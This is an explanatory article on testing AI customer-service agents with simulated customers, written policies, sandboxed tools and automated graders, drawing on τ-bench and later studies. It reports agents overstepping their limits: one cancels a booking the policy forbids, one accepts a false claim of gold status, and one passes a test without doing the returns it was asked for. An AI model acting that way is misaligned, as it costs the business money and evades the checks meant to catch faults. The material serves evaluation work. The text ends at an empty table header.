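# Testing AI customer-service agents before deployment with simulated customers and automated graders

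## How a simulated test of a customer-service agent works

An AI customer-service agent is a language model that talks with customers and acts for them in a company's computer systems, for example by looking up an order, sending a refund or moving a passenger to another flight. It works under a policy, a set of written business rules for what it may do, for whom, and under what conditions. In a simulated test, the agent talks with a second language model that plays the customer, and software scores the result. The agent works on copied or invented records, so its mistakes do no harm.

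Watching an agent handle a request or two is quicker than running a simulated test, but it shows less about the agent's reliability. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, describes reliable help from start to finish as "easy to demo and hard to measure" in *τ³-Bench*. Whoever gives the demonstration picks the request, and the viewer usually sees the agent's messages but not the records. In an example from the AI company Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A language model's replies also vary from run to run, so a request that goes well once may go badly the next time. On the banking scenarios in Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, from 2026, the model GPT-5.5 succeeded 37.4% of the time on a single try, but the rate for four successes out of four was only 20.6%. Those figures imply that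 after one good run, the chance of three more in a row was about 55%.

### The five parts

A proper test needs an agent, a policy, tools with records behind them, a simulated customer and a grader. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, put these together for an invented airline and an invented online shop, and most later work on such agents follows their layout. (The Greek letter tau stands for tool, agent and user.)

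A customer-service agent consists of a model and the program around it, which gives the model its instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic points out that a test measures the two together. If a team rewrites the instructions, it has changed the agent, and earlier test results may no longer hold.

In τ-bench, the policy is a few pages of plain text that the agent receives as standing instructions. The airline's policy includes baggage allowances by cabin and membership tier and limits on combining payment methods. It also requires the agent to list the details of any booking change and get an explicit yes before making it. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy, the success rate of gpt-4o, the best model they tested, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, where the rules are close to common sense. An agent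 can evidently do quite well on a test with obvious rules while making little use of the policy.

The agent can access the records only through tools. Each tool call either reads a record, as `get_reservation_details` does, or changes one, as `cancel_reservation` does. The airline's records cover 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The tools enforce some policy rules by returning an error, for example when a payment method is not in the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the policy text, and the agent gets no warning if it breaks one.

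The simulated customer is a language model with a written brief that the agent never sees. The brief gives it an identity, a goal, preferences and a manner. For example, one shopper in τ-bench wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, and is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". Like a real customer, the simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. It ends the conversation by sending a stop signal. The complete conversation, including the tool calls, is called an episode. The brief, the starting records and the expected result make up a scenario, which a team can run repeatedly.

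A grader is a program that automatically scores an episode. τ-bench uses fixed code, which compares the final database with the expected one and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as a refund amount. This works because its designers wrote each brief so that only one final state of the database could be right. The other common grader is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the episode and returns a verdict. Fixed code costs little to run and gives repeatable results, but it can misgrade an agent that does something valid but unexpected. An LLM judge can handle open-ended conversation, but its verdicts can vary and need checking against human ones.

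### A cancellation that should not have happened

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an episode in which a customer wants to cancel a flight booking but the airline's policy forbids it. The agent cancels the booking anyway, and the conversation ends politely.

The airline policy that Yao and colleagues published shows how this can happen. Customers may cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class passengers can still cancel, but economy passengers need travel insurance and a reason it covers (health or weather). Suppose a customer bought an uninsured economy ticket four days ago and has simply changed plans. The episode might run as follows.

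1. The customer asks to cancel the trip.
2. The agent asks for the user ID, the reservation number and the reason, as the policy requires.
3. The agent reads the reservation. The record shows the cabin, the date of booking and the lack of insurance, which is all it needs in order to refuse.
4. The agent instead sets out the details of the cancellation and asks for confirmation. The customer says yes.
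5. The agent calls `cancel_reservation`. The tool does not check the cancellation rules, so it returns no error and the database changes.
6. The agent promises a refund in five to seven business days. The customer says thank you and leaves.

In this conversation, the airline is about to refund a fare that it was entitled to keep, though someone reading only the messages might think the service was good. In Im's study, the episode passed an LLM judge's review but failed a check that compared the database with its expected state.

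### Four questions about one episode

In this case, it helps to ask separately whether the outcome was right, whether the agent followed the policy, whether it used its tools correctly, and whether a human should have taken over. A single judgment of how well the agent did would be too coarse.

The outcome was wrong because the reservation should still exist, even though the customer got exactly what they asked for. An outcome counts as correct only if it matches the scenario's expected result, which can be too narrow. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 once found a loophole in a benchmark's policy while booking a flight. It failed the scenario as written, although Anthropic considered its solution better for the customer.

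The agent broke the cancellation rule but followed at least two other policy rules by asking for the reason and getting a clear yes. A single verdict on compliance would not show that it followed some rules and broke another.

Tool use is awkward to grade. The call named a real tool and the correct reservation, and it ran without error, so it would pass a check for valid calls. But it would fail a check against the writes the scenario requires, because the scenario requires none. A team has to decide which check defines "correct" tool use.

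The agent did not need to transfer the customer to a human. Under the policy, the agent must refuse requests that break the rules and transfer a customer only when the request is outside what the agent can do. But if the customer had already flown the outbound leg, the same policy would have required a transfer.

Changing one or two details of the case is enough to make the answers differ. In the table, "tool calls" covers only reads and writes, and the last column shows whether the agent made the right choice about involving a member of staff.

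| Booking and what the agent does | Outcome | Policy | Tool calls | Human or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured economy ticket; agent cancels it | Wrong | Broken | Valid, but no write was due | Right |
| Same ticket; agent refuses and explains why | Right | Followed | Right | Right |
| Same ticket; agent transfers the customer instead of refusing | Right | Broken | Right | Wrong |
| Same ticket; agent first looks up a non-existent reservation number, then finds the booking and refuses | Right | Followed | Wrong at first | Right |
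| Business-class ticket; agent cancels without asking for a yes | Right | Broken | Right | Right |
| Half-flown trip; agent refuses and leaves it there | Right | Broken | Right | Wrong |

Five of the six rows end with the database in the correct state, but four of those five still contain a fault. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a full score from their own grader "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a successful episode.

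In Im's study, two annotators labelled 120 episodes and, after settling their differences, judged 83 compliant with the policy but only 68 correct as to the task. So at least 15 episodes were judged compliant even though the agent handled the customer's request incorrectly. Im chose the sample partly for disagreement between graders, so it can't be used to estimate how common such episodes are. The annotators also judged compliance by the final state and forgave missteps that the agent had corrected.

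A test can apply several graders to one scenario and record their scores separately. In an example from Anthropic, a customer wants a refund. Code checks that the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the amount was no more than $100 and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. An LLM judge rates whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

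### From scripted users to τ-bench

Simulated customers are older than today's language models. Earlier dialogue systems filled slots. A travel system, for instance, had to collect an origin, a destination and a date before it could act. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes the usual simulator for such systems. Each conversation began with a random goal hidden from the system, and the simulated user kept a stack of things still to say or ask, which hand-written rules updated after every turn. Some of these simulators exchanged coded meanings instead of sentences. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) describes one in which rules chose what to say and a separate neural network put it into words. Simulators were used mainly for training, because a system that learns by trial and error needs far more conversations than real people will supply. When researchers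 used them for evaluation, they relied on simple measures such as the success rate, according to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023).

τ-bench replaced the rules with a paragraph of plain English, and the same brief produced different wording on every run. It has 115 scenarios for the shop and 50 for the airline. Its customers can only talk, which doesn't suit technical support, where the customer has to do things like restart the phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore added a telecom company whose customers have their own tools, 15 that read the state of a mock phone and 15 that change it. The agent cannot switch off airplane mode and must get the customer to do it. Each side's actions also affect the other. For example, when the agent enables roaming on the account, the customer's phone can connect abroad.

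The telecom scenarios are built by combining smaller parts. Each part has a function that causes a fault (switch airplane mode on), one or more tool calls that fix it, and a test of the final state (the phone has service). Combining the parts gave 2,285 scenarios, of which Barres and colleagues kept a balanced set of 114. To measure how much the customer adds to the difficulty, they also ran a version in which the agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled every tool itself, including those on the phone. Success rates were lower with the simulated customer, by 18 percentage points for gpt-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini, so a test without one would have considerably overstated how well both agents could help a customer.

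The scores from those years are out of date. In 2024, gpt-4o succeeded in about 61% of shop episodes and 35% of airline episodes, and in 2025, gpt-4.1 succeeded in 34% of telecom episodes. By spring 2026, according to Sierra, the leading models routinely scored above 80% in all three domains. In a November 2026 run of 142 models in OpenRouter's *Benchmarks*, the top airline score was 80.0%.

Errors in the test itself caused some of the early failures. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline scenarios, including incorrect answer keys and contradictions in the policy. Sierra merged a large batch of corrections in March 2026, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart published that October, still lists unsolvable scenarios among the benchmark's limitations. Im's agents ran on gpt-4.1 and a smaller version of it, so the failure rates in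 that study also reflect an older generation of models.

Newer tests in the same family have harder tasks. In the banking scenarios, the agent must search 698 company documents for the rules that apply. In the most recent test, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), an AI system must build a customer-service agent from a company's records and a client's requirements, and simulated customers then try out the agent. The best system's agents passed 23.9% of the test episodes, compared with 82.2% for reference agents that experts had built.

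## Choosing scenarios and writing the expected results

A test set should resemble the company's real traffic, so that its pass rate reflects how well the agent would handle that traffic, and it should also contain the rare conversations that could do serious harm. One random sample can't do both, so a team starts with common requests from its logs, then adds cases at the limits of each policy clause, cases that involve several clauses, and finally a list of high-risk cases.

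### From common requests to high-risk ones

Logs of past conversations supply the common requests. The team sorts them by type (cancel a booking, change an address, chase a refund), counts each type's share of the traffic and draws a random sample from every type, so that one frequent request doesn't fill the set. The sample should include conversations that the customer abandoned or a member of staff had to finish, because smooth conversations alone make an easy test. However, logs only show what people asked of the old service. If the old chatbot couldn't give refunds, many customers may have stopped asking it for them.

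The team writes the next cases from the policy, with one case just inside each clause's limit and one just outside. The pairs below use rules from τ-bench's airline policy.

| Clause | Just inside | Just outside |
|---|---|---|
| Customers may cancel any booking within 24 hours | Uninsured economy ticket, 23 hours old: cancel | Same ticket, 25 hours old: refuse |
| Insurance permits cancellation for health or weather | Insured economy passenger is ill: cancel | Same passenger has changed plans: refuse |
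| Only some customers qualify for a certificate after a delay | Silver member complains and changes the delayed booking: may offer $50 per passenger | Regular member, uninsured and in economy, does the same: no certificate |
| The agent transfers requests it cannot handle | Customer has flown the first leg and wants to cancel the rest: transfer | Customer hasn't flown but has no right to cancel: refuse, no transfer |

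The two cases in a pair should differ in only one fact. This is easy to get wrong when policy clauses overlap. For example, a business-class ticket bought 25 hours ago doesn't test the time limit, because business-class passengers can cancel anyway. A team needs both cases in each pair, since an agent that refused every cancellation would pass every case where refusal is correct.

Writing the pairs also tests whether the policy is clear. Cao (2026) notes in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* that the airline's policy doesn't say whether a booking exactly 24 hours old still qualifies, or when the 24 hours start. If the policy's owner can't answer such a question, the agent has no way to determine the answer either.

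The next scenarios combine clauses. Twenty clauses make 190 possible pairs, too many to write by hand, so it makes sense to start with pairs where acting under one clause may change whether the other applies. For instance, upgrading a ticket might change which cancellation rule covers it.

There is some evidence that targeted cases are worth the work. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a flight-booking agent with 20 policies and counted how many it broke at least once in 50 conversations. A scripted set of conversations exposed violations of one policy. Simulated customers trained to look for violations exposed 11, partly by combining several ordinary constraints, such as a budget and a group size, in one request. But the scripted set did equally well once an expert had supplied the trigger for each policy, which is roughly what writing scenarios clause by clause does. The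 agent seldom got beyond searching for flights, so the rules on booking and cancelling went largely untested. A scenario about a cancellation rule has to bring the agent to the point where it could cancel something.

The high-risk list starts from what could go badly wrong, however rarely it comes up:

- **Money:** a refund above the agent's limit, or a second refund for the same order.
- **Identity:** someone who knows the customer's name and order number but fails the security check. There should also be a genuine customer who has lost access to the email address on file.
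- **Private data:** a request for another passenger's address or travel dates.
- **Vulnerable customers:** a recently bereaved or confused person who may agree to a charge without understanding it.
- **Manipulative customers:** a false claim of status, an invented promise from a previous member of staff, or simple persistence after a refusal.

One of τ-bench's airline customers falsely claims gold membership. In Cao's runs, the model Mistral-Large-3 accepted the claim and offered compensation in two of four attempts, though a lookup would have shown that the customer was a regular member.

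Most high-risk scenarios should give the agent a chance to make a wrong write. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' episodes with successful reference episodes. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each additional mismatch in the number of writes cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for reads. Part of that difference comes from the grading, because a surplus write usually changes the database and a surplus read never does. But writes also send out money and cancel flights, and they made up only 14–18% of the steps.

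### A finished scenario

This is how the 25-hour ticket might look as a complete scenario.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and group | Cancellation just outside the 24-hour limit; edge case |
| Clauses | 24-hour rule, insurance rule |
| Clock | 15 May 2024, 15:00 |
| Starting records | Regular member; one economy ticket for 20 May, bought on 14 May at 14:00 with a credit card; no insurance; flight on time |
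| Customer's goal | Cancel the trip and get the money back |
| Facts the customer can give | User ID, reservation number, reason (a change of plan) |
| Customer's limits | Won't accept an upgrade, another flight or a new booking; leaves after a clear refusal |
| Expected final records | Same as the starting records |
| Expected writes | None; any number of reads is fine |
| Customer must learn | That this booking does not qualify for cancellation |
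| Transfer to a human | No |
| Origin of the answer | Policy version, author of the expected result, name of the second reader |

In the partner case, the purchase time changes to 16:00, so the ticket is 23 hours old and the expected records show a cancelled reservation.

Several of these fields exist because benchmark authors once left them vague. The clock matters because a scenario with dates in the past can make the requested action impossible. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned airline test lists this fault among its reasons for excluding tasks. Cuadron and colleagues judged the customer's instructions too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. In some, the payment details were ambiguous because the customer wanted to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and the answer key accepted only one.

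The customer's refusal to upgrade avoids a less obvious ambiguity. Business passengers can cancel, but it is unclear under the airline's policy whether an economy ticket that the customer has just upgraded counts as business. If the brief did not include the refusal, an agent could upgrade the ticket and then cancel it, and that could reasonably count as correct.

### Generating scenarios and measuring coverage

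Language models can write scenarios in bulk. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) uses a generator called IntellAgent, which combines policy clauses automatically. IntellAgent divides the policy into workflows, such as booking and cancelling, and extracts the rules for each. It then builds a graph in which every rule is a node and each link holds an estimate of how likely two rules are to come up in the same conversation. A random walk through the graph selects a set of rules, and a language model writes a customer request and an expected behaviour based on them. Finally, IntellAgent creates matching records.

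The expected behaviours need checking. When Koren and colleagues read the airline scenarios that had scored badly, they found five recurring faults in the expected behaviours: invented steps, failure to collect required information, failure to ask for confirmation, wrong compensation and actions that the policy forbids. In one scenario the customer wanted only to cancel, but the expected behaviour required the agent to first help change the booking and ask for a payment method, so a correct agent would have failed the test.

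Koren and colleagues propose four measures for a whole test set, all of which rely on an LLM judge. For the first two, the judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the expected behaviour fits the customer's request and how well it fits the policy. The third is the average number of rules that the customer asks the agent to break in each scenario. The fourth is coverage, the share of rules that customers ask the agent to break in at least three scenarios. If a policy has 40 rules and 16 of them meet that threshold, coverage is 40%. Coverage counts only requests that conflict with a rule because almost every scenario is relevant to most rules, so counting all relevant scenarios would give a result near 100% for nearly any test set. It therefore leaves out cases just inside a limit, which a team has to count separately.

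To check the measures, the researchers damaged test sets, for example by swapping the expected behaviours of 20% to 80% of the scenarios, and the scores fell as they should. On 50 scenarios, the judges' scores had rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.67 with one human annotator's. That is good enough to find weak scenarios to reread, but I would be wary of treating small score differences as meaningful.

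The 50 airline scenarios in τ³-bench, Sierra's corrected version of the benchmark, scored 31% on the coverage measure with one judge and 46% with another. The scenarios evidently leave a good part of the airline's policy unchallenged, though the gap between the judges shows that the figure is rough. The scenarios also averaged 0.4 to 0.6 rule-breaking requests each, compared with 1.5 to 2.3 in the best generated sets.

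Taking existing scenarios down unusual paths also widens a test. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) starts with some complete episodes and saves the state of the agent, the records and the conversation before every customer turn.

1. A language model reads an episode and picks the customer turn where a different reply would most change what the agent does next.
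2. The simulator writes three alternative replies that keep the customer's goal.
3. A program turns each reply into a vector and keeps the one with the lowest cosine similarity to the original, meaning the one furthest from it in meaning.
4. The conversation resumes from the saved state with the new reply.

Branching from partway through a conversation avoids replaying its opening. On the airline tasks, with gpt-oss-120b as the agent, six full runs per task used 1.1 million tokens and found failures in 40 tasks. Two full runs plus four branches used 1.0 million and found failures in 43. The gain in coverage is modest, and the pass rate from such a search can't be used to estimate the live pass rate, because the method deliberately picks unusual replies. The simulator may also have caused some of the failures. An LLM judge found that 25% of customer messages in the branches and 28% in the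 ordinary runs strayed from the task's purpose.

Scenarios can also vary in who is asking. In *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Ling and colleagues generate customers from business data, which helps when a new product has no logs. Each persona has seven adjustable personality dimensions. For stress tests, they add ten adversarial archetypes aimed at five ways agents might fail. Zhang and colleagues chose the archetypes with a greedy set-cover method, which starts from a list of failures and repeatedly adds the archetype that covers the most failures still uncovered, so it can't account for failures missing from the list.

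In one test of an agent that enrols sellers, a plain version failed on 61% of the adversarial personas and a version that reasoned step by step failed on 50%. Versions that tracked the state of the conversation reached the goal 75–77% of the time, and the team chose that design. Many of the simulated customers' personality settings had large effects on behaviour, but only 19% of the pairings between a setting and a measured behaviour were strongly linear, so doubling a customer's "impatience" may not double any measured behaviour. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) describes a larger scheme with 23 dimensions. Across 64,698 simulated conversations, goal achievement differed by 15.8 percentage points between personas, so a test set in which every customer is calm and clear could overstate how well the agent performs.

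### Weighting the groups

Suppose common requests make up 90% of traffic and the agent passes 95% of them. Edge cases are 9% of traffic and pass at 70%, and high-risk cases are 1% and pass at 50%. Weighting each pass rate by its share of traffic gives

0.90 × 95% + 0.09 × 70% + 0.01 × 50% = 85.5% + 6.3% + 0.5% = 92.3%.

This score is a fair estimate of how often the agent would succeed if live customers behaved like the simulated ones. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to release the agent, because the agent fails half the high-risk cases and those failures barely affect the score. If it failed every high-risk case, the score would still be 91.8%, and an improvement from 95% to 96% on common requests would more than offset the drop. At 100,000 conversations a month, a 50% failure rate on high-risk cases means 500 mishandled cases a month, involving problems such as stolen accounts and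 wrongly paid refunds.

Each group therefore needs its own threshold, and the agent has to meet all of them. The weighted score is still useful for planning, such as estimating how much work will remain for staff. The test set should include as many high-risk scenarios as the risk warrants, with the traffic weights applied afterwards. If a set of 200 scenarios followed the traffic shares, only two would be high-risk, which is too few to measure how well the agent handles such cases.

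### Wrong answer keys

All of these percentages depend on the expected results being right, but many of the expected results in τ-bench were wrong. One shop task required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, although the policy requires exchanges to be for a different option. Other answer keys listed the wrong passengers or included cancelling flights that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel.

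Cuadron and colleagues, at Amazon, went through every airline and shop task, corrected the keys and filled out the vague instructions. They estimate that the faults had capped airline scores at roughly 70%. The corrections also changed the order of the models:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
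| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first without any change to the model. Wrong answer keys may not explain the whole rise, because clearer instructions may also have made some tasks easier. But a company choosing between these three models on the original scores would have ranked the best one last.

Some of the corrections allow more than one answer. One customer wanted a different flight, a change of passenger and three extra bags. The original key listed these updates in one sequence, and the corrected key accepts three. Another corrected key accepts a new booking with either no bags or three free ones, since both fit the request and the policy.

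A key can also be wrong about what the agent should tell the customer. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in a different paper that is also called *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, describe a customer who wants to cancel two reservations and know the total cost of the other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306. The agent made all the right tool calls and gave the total as $708, but it failed because the key required the text "1628", a figure that includes the reservations the customer was cancelling. (The paper files this case under the shop domain, though it plainly concerns flights.)

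Errors in the agent's favour are harder to notice. In another case from the same audit, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without processing either return. The agent passed because the expected database was unchanged and nothing else in the key required a return. Across four families of benchmarks, three experts disagreed with 92 of 496 official verdicts. They disagreed with 11 of the 112 τ²-bench verdicts, of which eight were false fails and three were false passes.

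### Policies without one right answer

Sometimes the expected result and the agent's different result are both defensible. Cao calls this a policy loophole, where the policy text doesn't cover the case, is ambiguous or contradicts itself, and a competent agent could justify more than one action. Seven of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench depended on such a loophole.

Two of the tasks involve basic economy tickets. The policy lets customers change the cabin on these tickets but not the flights. It doesn't specify whether the agent may upgrade a ticket to economy first and then change the flights. The answer key for one task has the agent do this, while the other key has it refuse.

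Two other tasks concern compensation for a delay. The policy lets the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In the original keys, customers who had changed nothing received the certificate. GPT-5 usually took the change to be a precondition, which is arguably the more natural reading, and Cuadron and colleagues treated one of these keys as a mistake. In one run, GPT-5 changed the customer's flights to meet the precondition and then issued a certificate for the expected $150. It failed because the expected database had no flight change. Whether all seven tasks are open to interpretation is a matter of judgment, as Cao acknowledges, but a team has a problem either way if readers of its policy disagree.

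Cao ran three models four times on each task. The models succeeded in 37% of runs on tasks with loopholes and 51% of runs on the others. GPT-5, the strongest model on tasks without loopholes, had the largest gap, at 64.5% without loopholes and 32.1% with them. The gap was about five points for each of the other two models. If the tasks with loopholes were merely hard, one would expect the strongest model to have the smallest gap. The sizes of the gaps are uncertain because each model had only 28 runs on tasks with loopholes, but the models were also less consistent from run to run on those tasks.

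Sierra's τ³-bench revised all seven tasks. Sierra credits its fixes largely to Amazon's audit and to outside contributors, including Anthropic. Cao compared the files and found that 29 of the 50 airline tasks had changed, including these seven (the announcement's summary figure is 27). Sierra rewrote customers' instructions and expected results but left the policy text unchanged. One basic economy customer now explicitly asks for the upgrade and then the flight change, and the other refuses to upgrade under any circumstances.

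Cao objects that this gives opposite answers to the same question. That seems a little strong, since both tasks fit a rule Cao proposes adding to the policy, that the agent may use the upgrade route only if the customer asks for it. The better objection is that the next person to write a scenario about basic economy will run into the same gap in the policy. A company has even more reason to fix the policy, because its live agent works from the same text and real customers won't follow a rewritten brief.

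A tool can sometimes close a gap in the policy instead. The shop's policy had two loopholes, but neither affected any task because the tools reject further changes once the agent has modified an order. The airline's tools check less, and its rules interact more. With only two domains to compare, Cao couldn't separate the effects of those two differences.

### Auditing the expected results

An audit can begin before the agent has run at all. Cao puts four questions to each clause:

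- Does it cover this situation?
- Does it deal with the edge cases?
- Is it clear how it combines with other clauses?
- Does it depend on an assumption that nobody has written down?

Reading the two policies this way turned up 17 loopholes, including 12 that no existing task had confirmed as a problem. The policy's owner should settle each one in writing. If the owner is content with either action, the scenario should accept both.

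Next, a second person works out the expected result from the policy and the records without seeing the first person's answer. Any disagreement points to a mistake or an unclear rule. It also helps to run the scenarios with a dummy agent that does nothing. Every scenario it passes needs another requirement, such as an explanation the customer must receive, so that a real agent can't pass by doing nothing.

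After the first real runs, the most suspicious scenarios are those that every model fails and those where a stronger model does worse than a weaker one. For example, none of Cao's 12 runs passed the $150 certificate task. The reviewers should also read a sample of the passes. If they read only failures, they will find only the errors that lower the agent's score, and every correction will raise it. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed 89 hours to review 496 episodes, or about 11 minutes each. At that rate, a full review of 200 episodes would take roughly a working week.

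Whenever an answer key or a policy clause changes, the team should regrade the old agent under the new version before comparing it with a new agent. Otherwise, the team can mistake a score increase caused by a corrected answer key for an improvement in the agent.

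## Building the simulated customer and the test tools

To run the 25-hour cancellation scenario, a team has to turn its fields into instructions for a language model that plays the customer, and connect the agent to tools that behave as if the booking existed. The choice of customer model can considerably affect the agent's results. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested one GPT-5.5 agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Over 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, the agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. A team comparing two agents should therefore use the same simulator for both.

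### What the simulated customer is told

For the 25-hour ticket, the instructions might read:

> You are Dana Reyes, an airline customer typing in the airline's chat window. Your plans have changed, and you want to cancel your trip and get a refund. Open with that request and nothing else. Your user ID is dana_reyes_4821 and your reservation number is QX7T2M. Give these, and your reason for cancelling, only when the agent asks for them. You bought the ticket yesterday afternoon but don't remember the exact time, and you don't know the airline's cancellation rules. If the agent asks for anything that isn't written here, say you don't know. You are polite but in a hurry, and you write one or two short sentences at a time. You won't accept an upgrade, another flight or a new booking. If the agent clearly refuses to cancel, accept that and leave the chat. Never leave in a message that asks a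 question or agrees to something. Wait until the agent has told you the result.

The agent never sees this brief, and the customer doesn't see the policy or the expected result. Dana's memory of the purchase time is deliberately vague so that the agent has to look up the record instead of taking the customer's word.

A simulated customer's goal can have too much detail or too little. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that a simulator with a fully specified goal just repeats it, while one with no goal is impossible to steer. Microsoft's *Conversation simulation*, a guide to the simulator in the open-source toolkit MLflow, recommends goals that describe an expected outcome and gives "Get help" as an example of one that is too vague. A customer-service scenario also needs exact facts, such as reservation numbers, so it makes sense to list those separately and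 leave the wording to the model.

The last paragraph of Dana's instructions deals with a common fault: a simulated customer may write "yes, please cancel it" and send the stop signal in the same message, so the agent never gets a turn to act. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) fixed this in τ²-bench with a rule that consent does not complete a task and that the customer must wait for the agent to report the outcome. A simulated customer also needs an instruction to leave after a refusal. MLflow's simulator ends a conversation when the customer has achieved the goal or after a maximum number of turns, ten by default. Dana should never achieve her goal, so without that instruction she might argue until the limit.

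### Where personas come from

A team can invent its personas. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* uses eight, such as `error_prone` and `budget_conscious`, and converts their numerical settings into sentences for the prompt. For example, a customer with low patience and high assertiveness escalates quickly when blocked.

Invented personas can cover any type of customer, including rare ones, but models interpret them very differently. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had six models play the customers in τ-bench, where some briefs include hand-written moods. Told "You are extremely distraught", Llama 3-70b added stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the moods and 514 without. Removing the moods raised the agent's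 average success rate on the shop tasks from 61.4% to 68.4% but made almost no difference on the airline tasks.

Simulated customers can also be based on business data. *SAGE*, by Shea, Lu and colleagues, starts from a company's ideal customer profile, which describes the customers most valuable to the business, and adds psychological and demographic traits. However, a support desk also has to serve customers who are nothing like that profile. *SAGE* also gives the simulated customer information from the agent's own knowledge base, so that its knowledge is closer to that of real users. This may suit a customer who has read the help pages, but it seems risky when testing refusals, since a customer who knows the refund rules may avoid asking for anything they forbid.

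Zhu and colleagues instead extracted 7,275 profiles from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. For each person, GPT-4o wrote up to 15 commands about style, each with examples from that person's messages. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, with the example "hmm i think the older people". The examples show how strong each habit should be. The simulator's prompt has two blocks, a scenario that determines what the customer says and a persona that determines how they say it.

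To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues simulated 600 real conversations with and without them, and an LLM judge decided whether each simulated customer matched the real one on five aspects. The profiles raised the overall match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched 93% of the time either way. On the other four aspects, which concern style and behaviour, the average match rate rose from about 7% to only 33%.

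The profiles also made the agent's task harder, lowering average success by 3.2 percentage points on the airline tasks and 3.5 on the shop tasks. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a realistic stress test, but some of their examples look more like faults in the simulator. One terse customer didn't say which two reservations to cancel, and the agent cancelled four. Another customer, with a hesitant persona, was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but agreed to cancel at once. The prompt may have contributed to these faults, since it gives the persona's style "HIGHEST priority".

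WildChat's users are also mostly young and well educated, with only 38 profiles of people aged 55 and over, and they were chatting with a general assistant rather than contacting customer service. A company with its own chat logs would do better to extract personas from those, and MLflow can generate goals and personas from past sessions. Whatever the source, simulated customers tend to make the agent's job too easy, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found by comparing them with real people.

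Some developers train models specifically to play users. These models now have only a small advantage over well-prompted general models, at least on one broad index of simulation ability. On that index, the 9-billion-parameter model in *MIMESIS* (2026) scored 65.7 and Claude Opus 5 scored 64.9. Price is a poor guide to quality. In Jain and Sandhu's test, Gemma-31B followed all its instructions in 84.5% of episodes at under 2 cents each, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 77.8% at 18 cents each.

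### Sandboxes and mocked tools

τ-bench's tools run on a sandbox, a working database that exists only for the test. When the agent cancels a booking, code changes the record, so every later lookup shows the cancellation and a grader can check the final records. However, the agent is dealing with the test builder's version of the tools. If the real cancellation service sometimes times out or rejects a date format, the agent will first encounter that with a live customer.

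Building a sandbox for every tool can be a lot of work. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) needed 281 tools from a company's production catalogue and mocked them with a language model, which reads the scenario and the required format and invents a suitable answer. The live tools were unsuitable because they limit request rates, could alter real customers' data and often have no separate test environment. Fixed answers were also unsuitable, because the right answer depends on the customer's account and history.

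Each invented answer has to agree with the earlier ones. If the first lookup returns an economy ticket, the second can't return a business-class one, and a lookup after a cancellation has to show the ticket as cancelled. Language models are bad at this. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the full records, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the tool's reply and the changes to the records. When the call should change nothing, every model left the records correct at least 97% of the time. Accuracy was far lower when the call should change something. DeepSeek-V3.2 got the records right in 22% of cases with one or two changes and 4% of cases with seven or more.

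In the cases with one or two changes, DeepSeek's reply to the agent was still right 80% of the time, so the conversation could look fine while the records were wrong. The test was strict because it required an exact match even where a record depended on something such as the current time, and the models ran without extended reasoning. Even so, a team should be cautious about using a mocked tool in a scenario with several writes.

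One remedy, which *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) suggests, is to store earlier calls and answers and show the model similar ones when it writes a new answer. This also helps keep answers the same when the team repeats a scenario, though a stored lookup goes out of date once the agent changes the record. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), a language model uses successful and failed calls to the real tool to write a Python program that imitates it. The program saves its records between calls, so the team gets something like a sandbox without writing each tool by hand.

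| Tools | What a write does | What a grader can check | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
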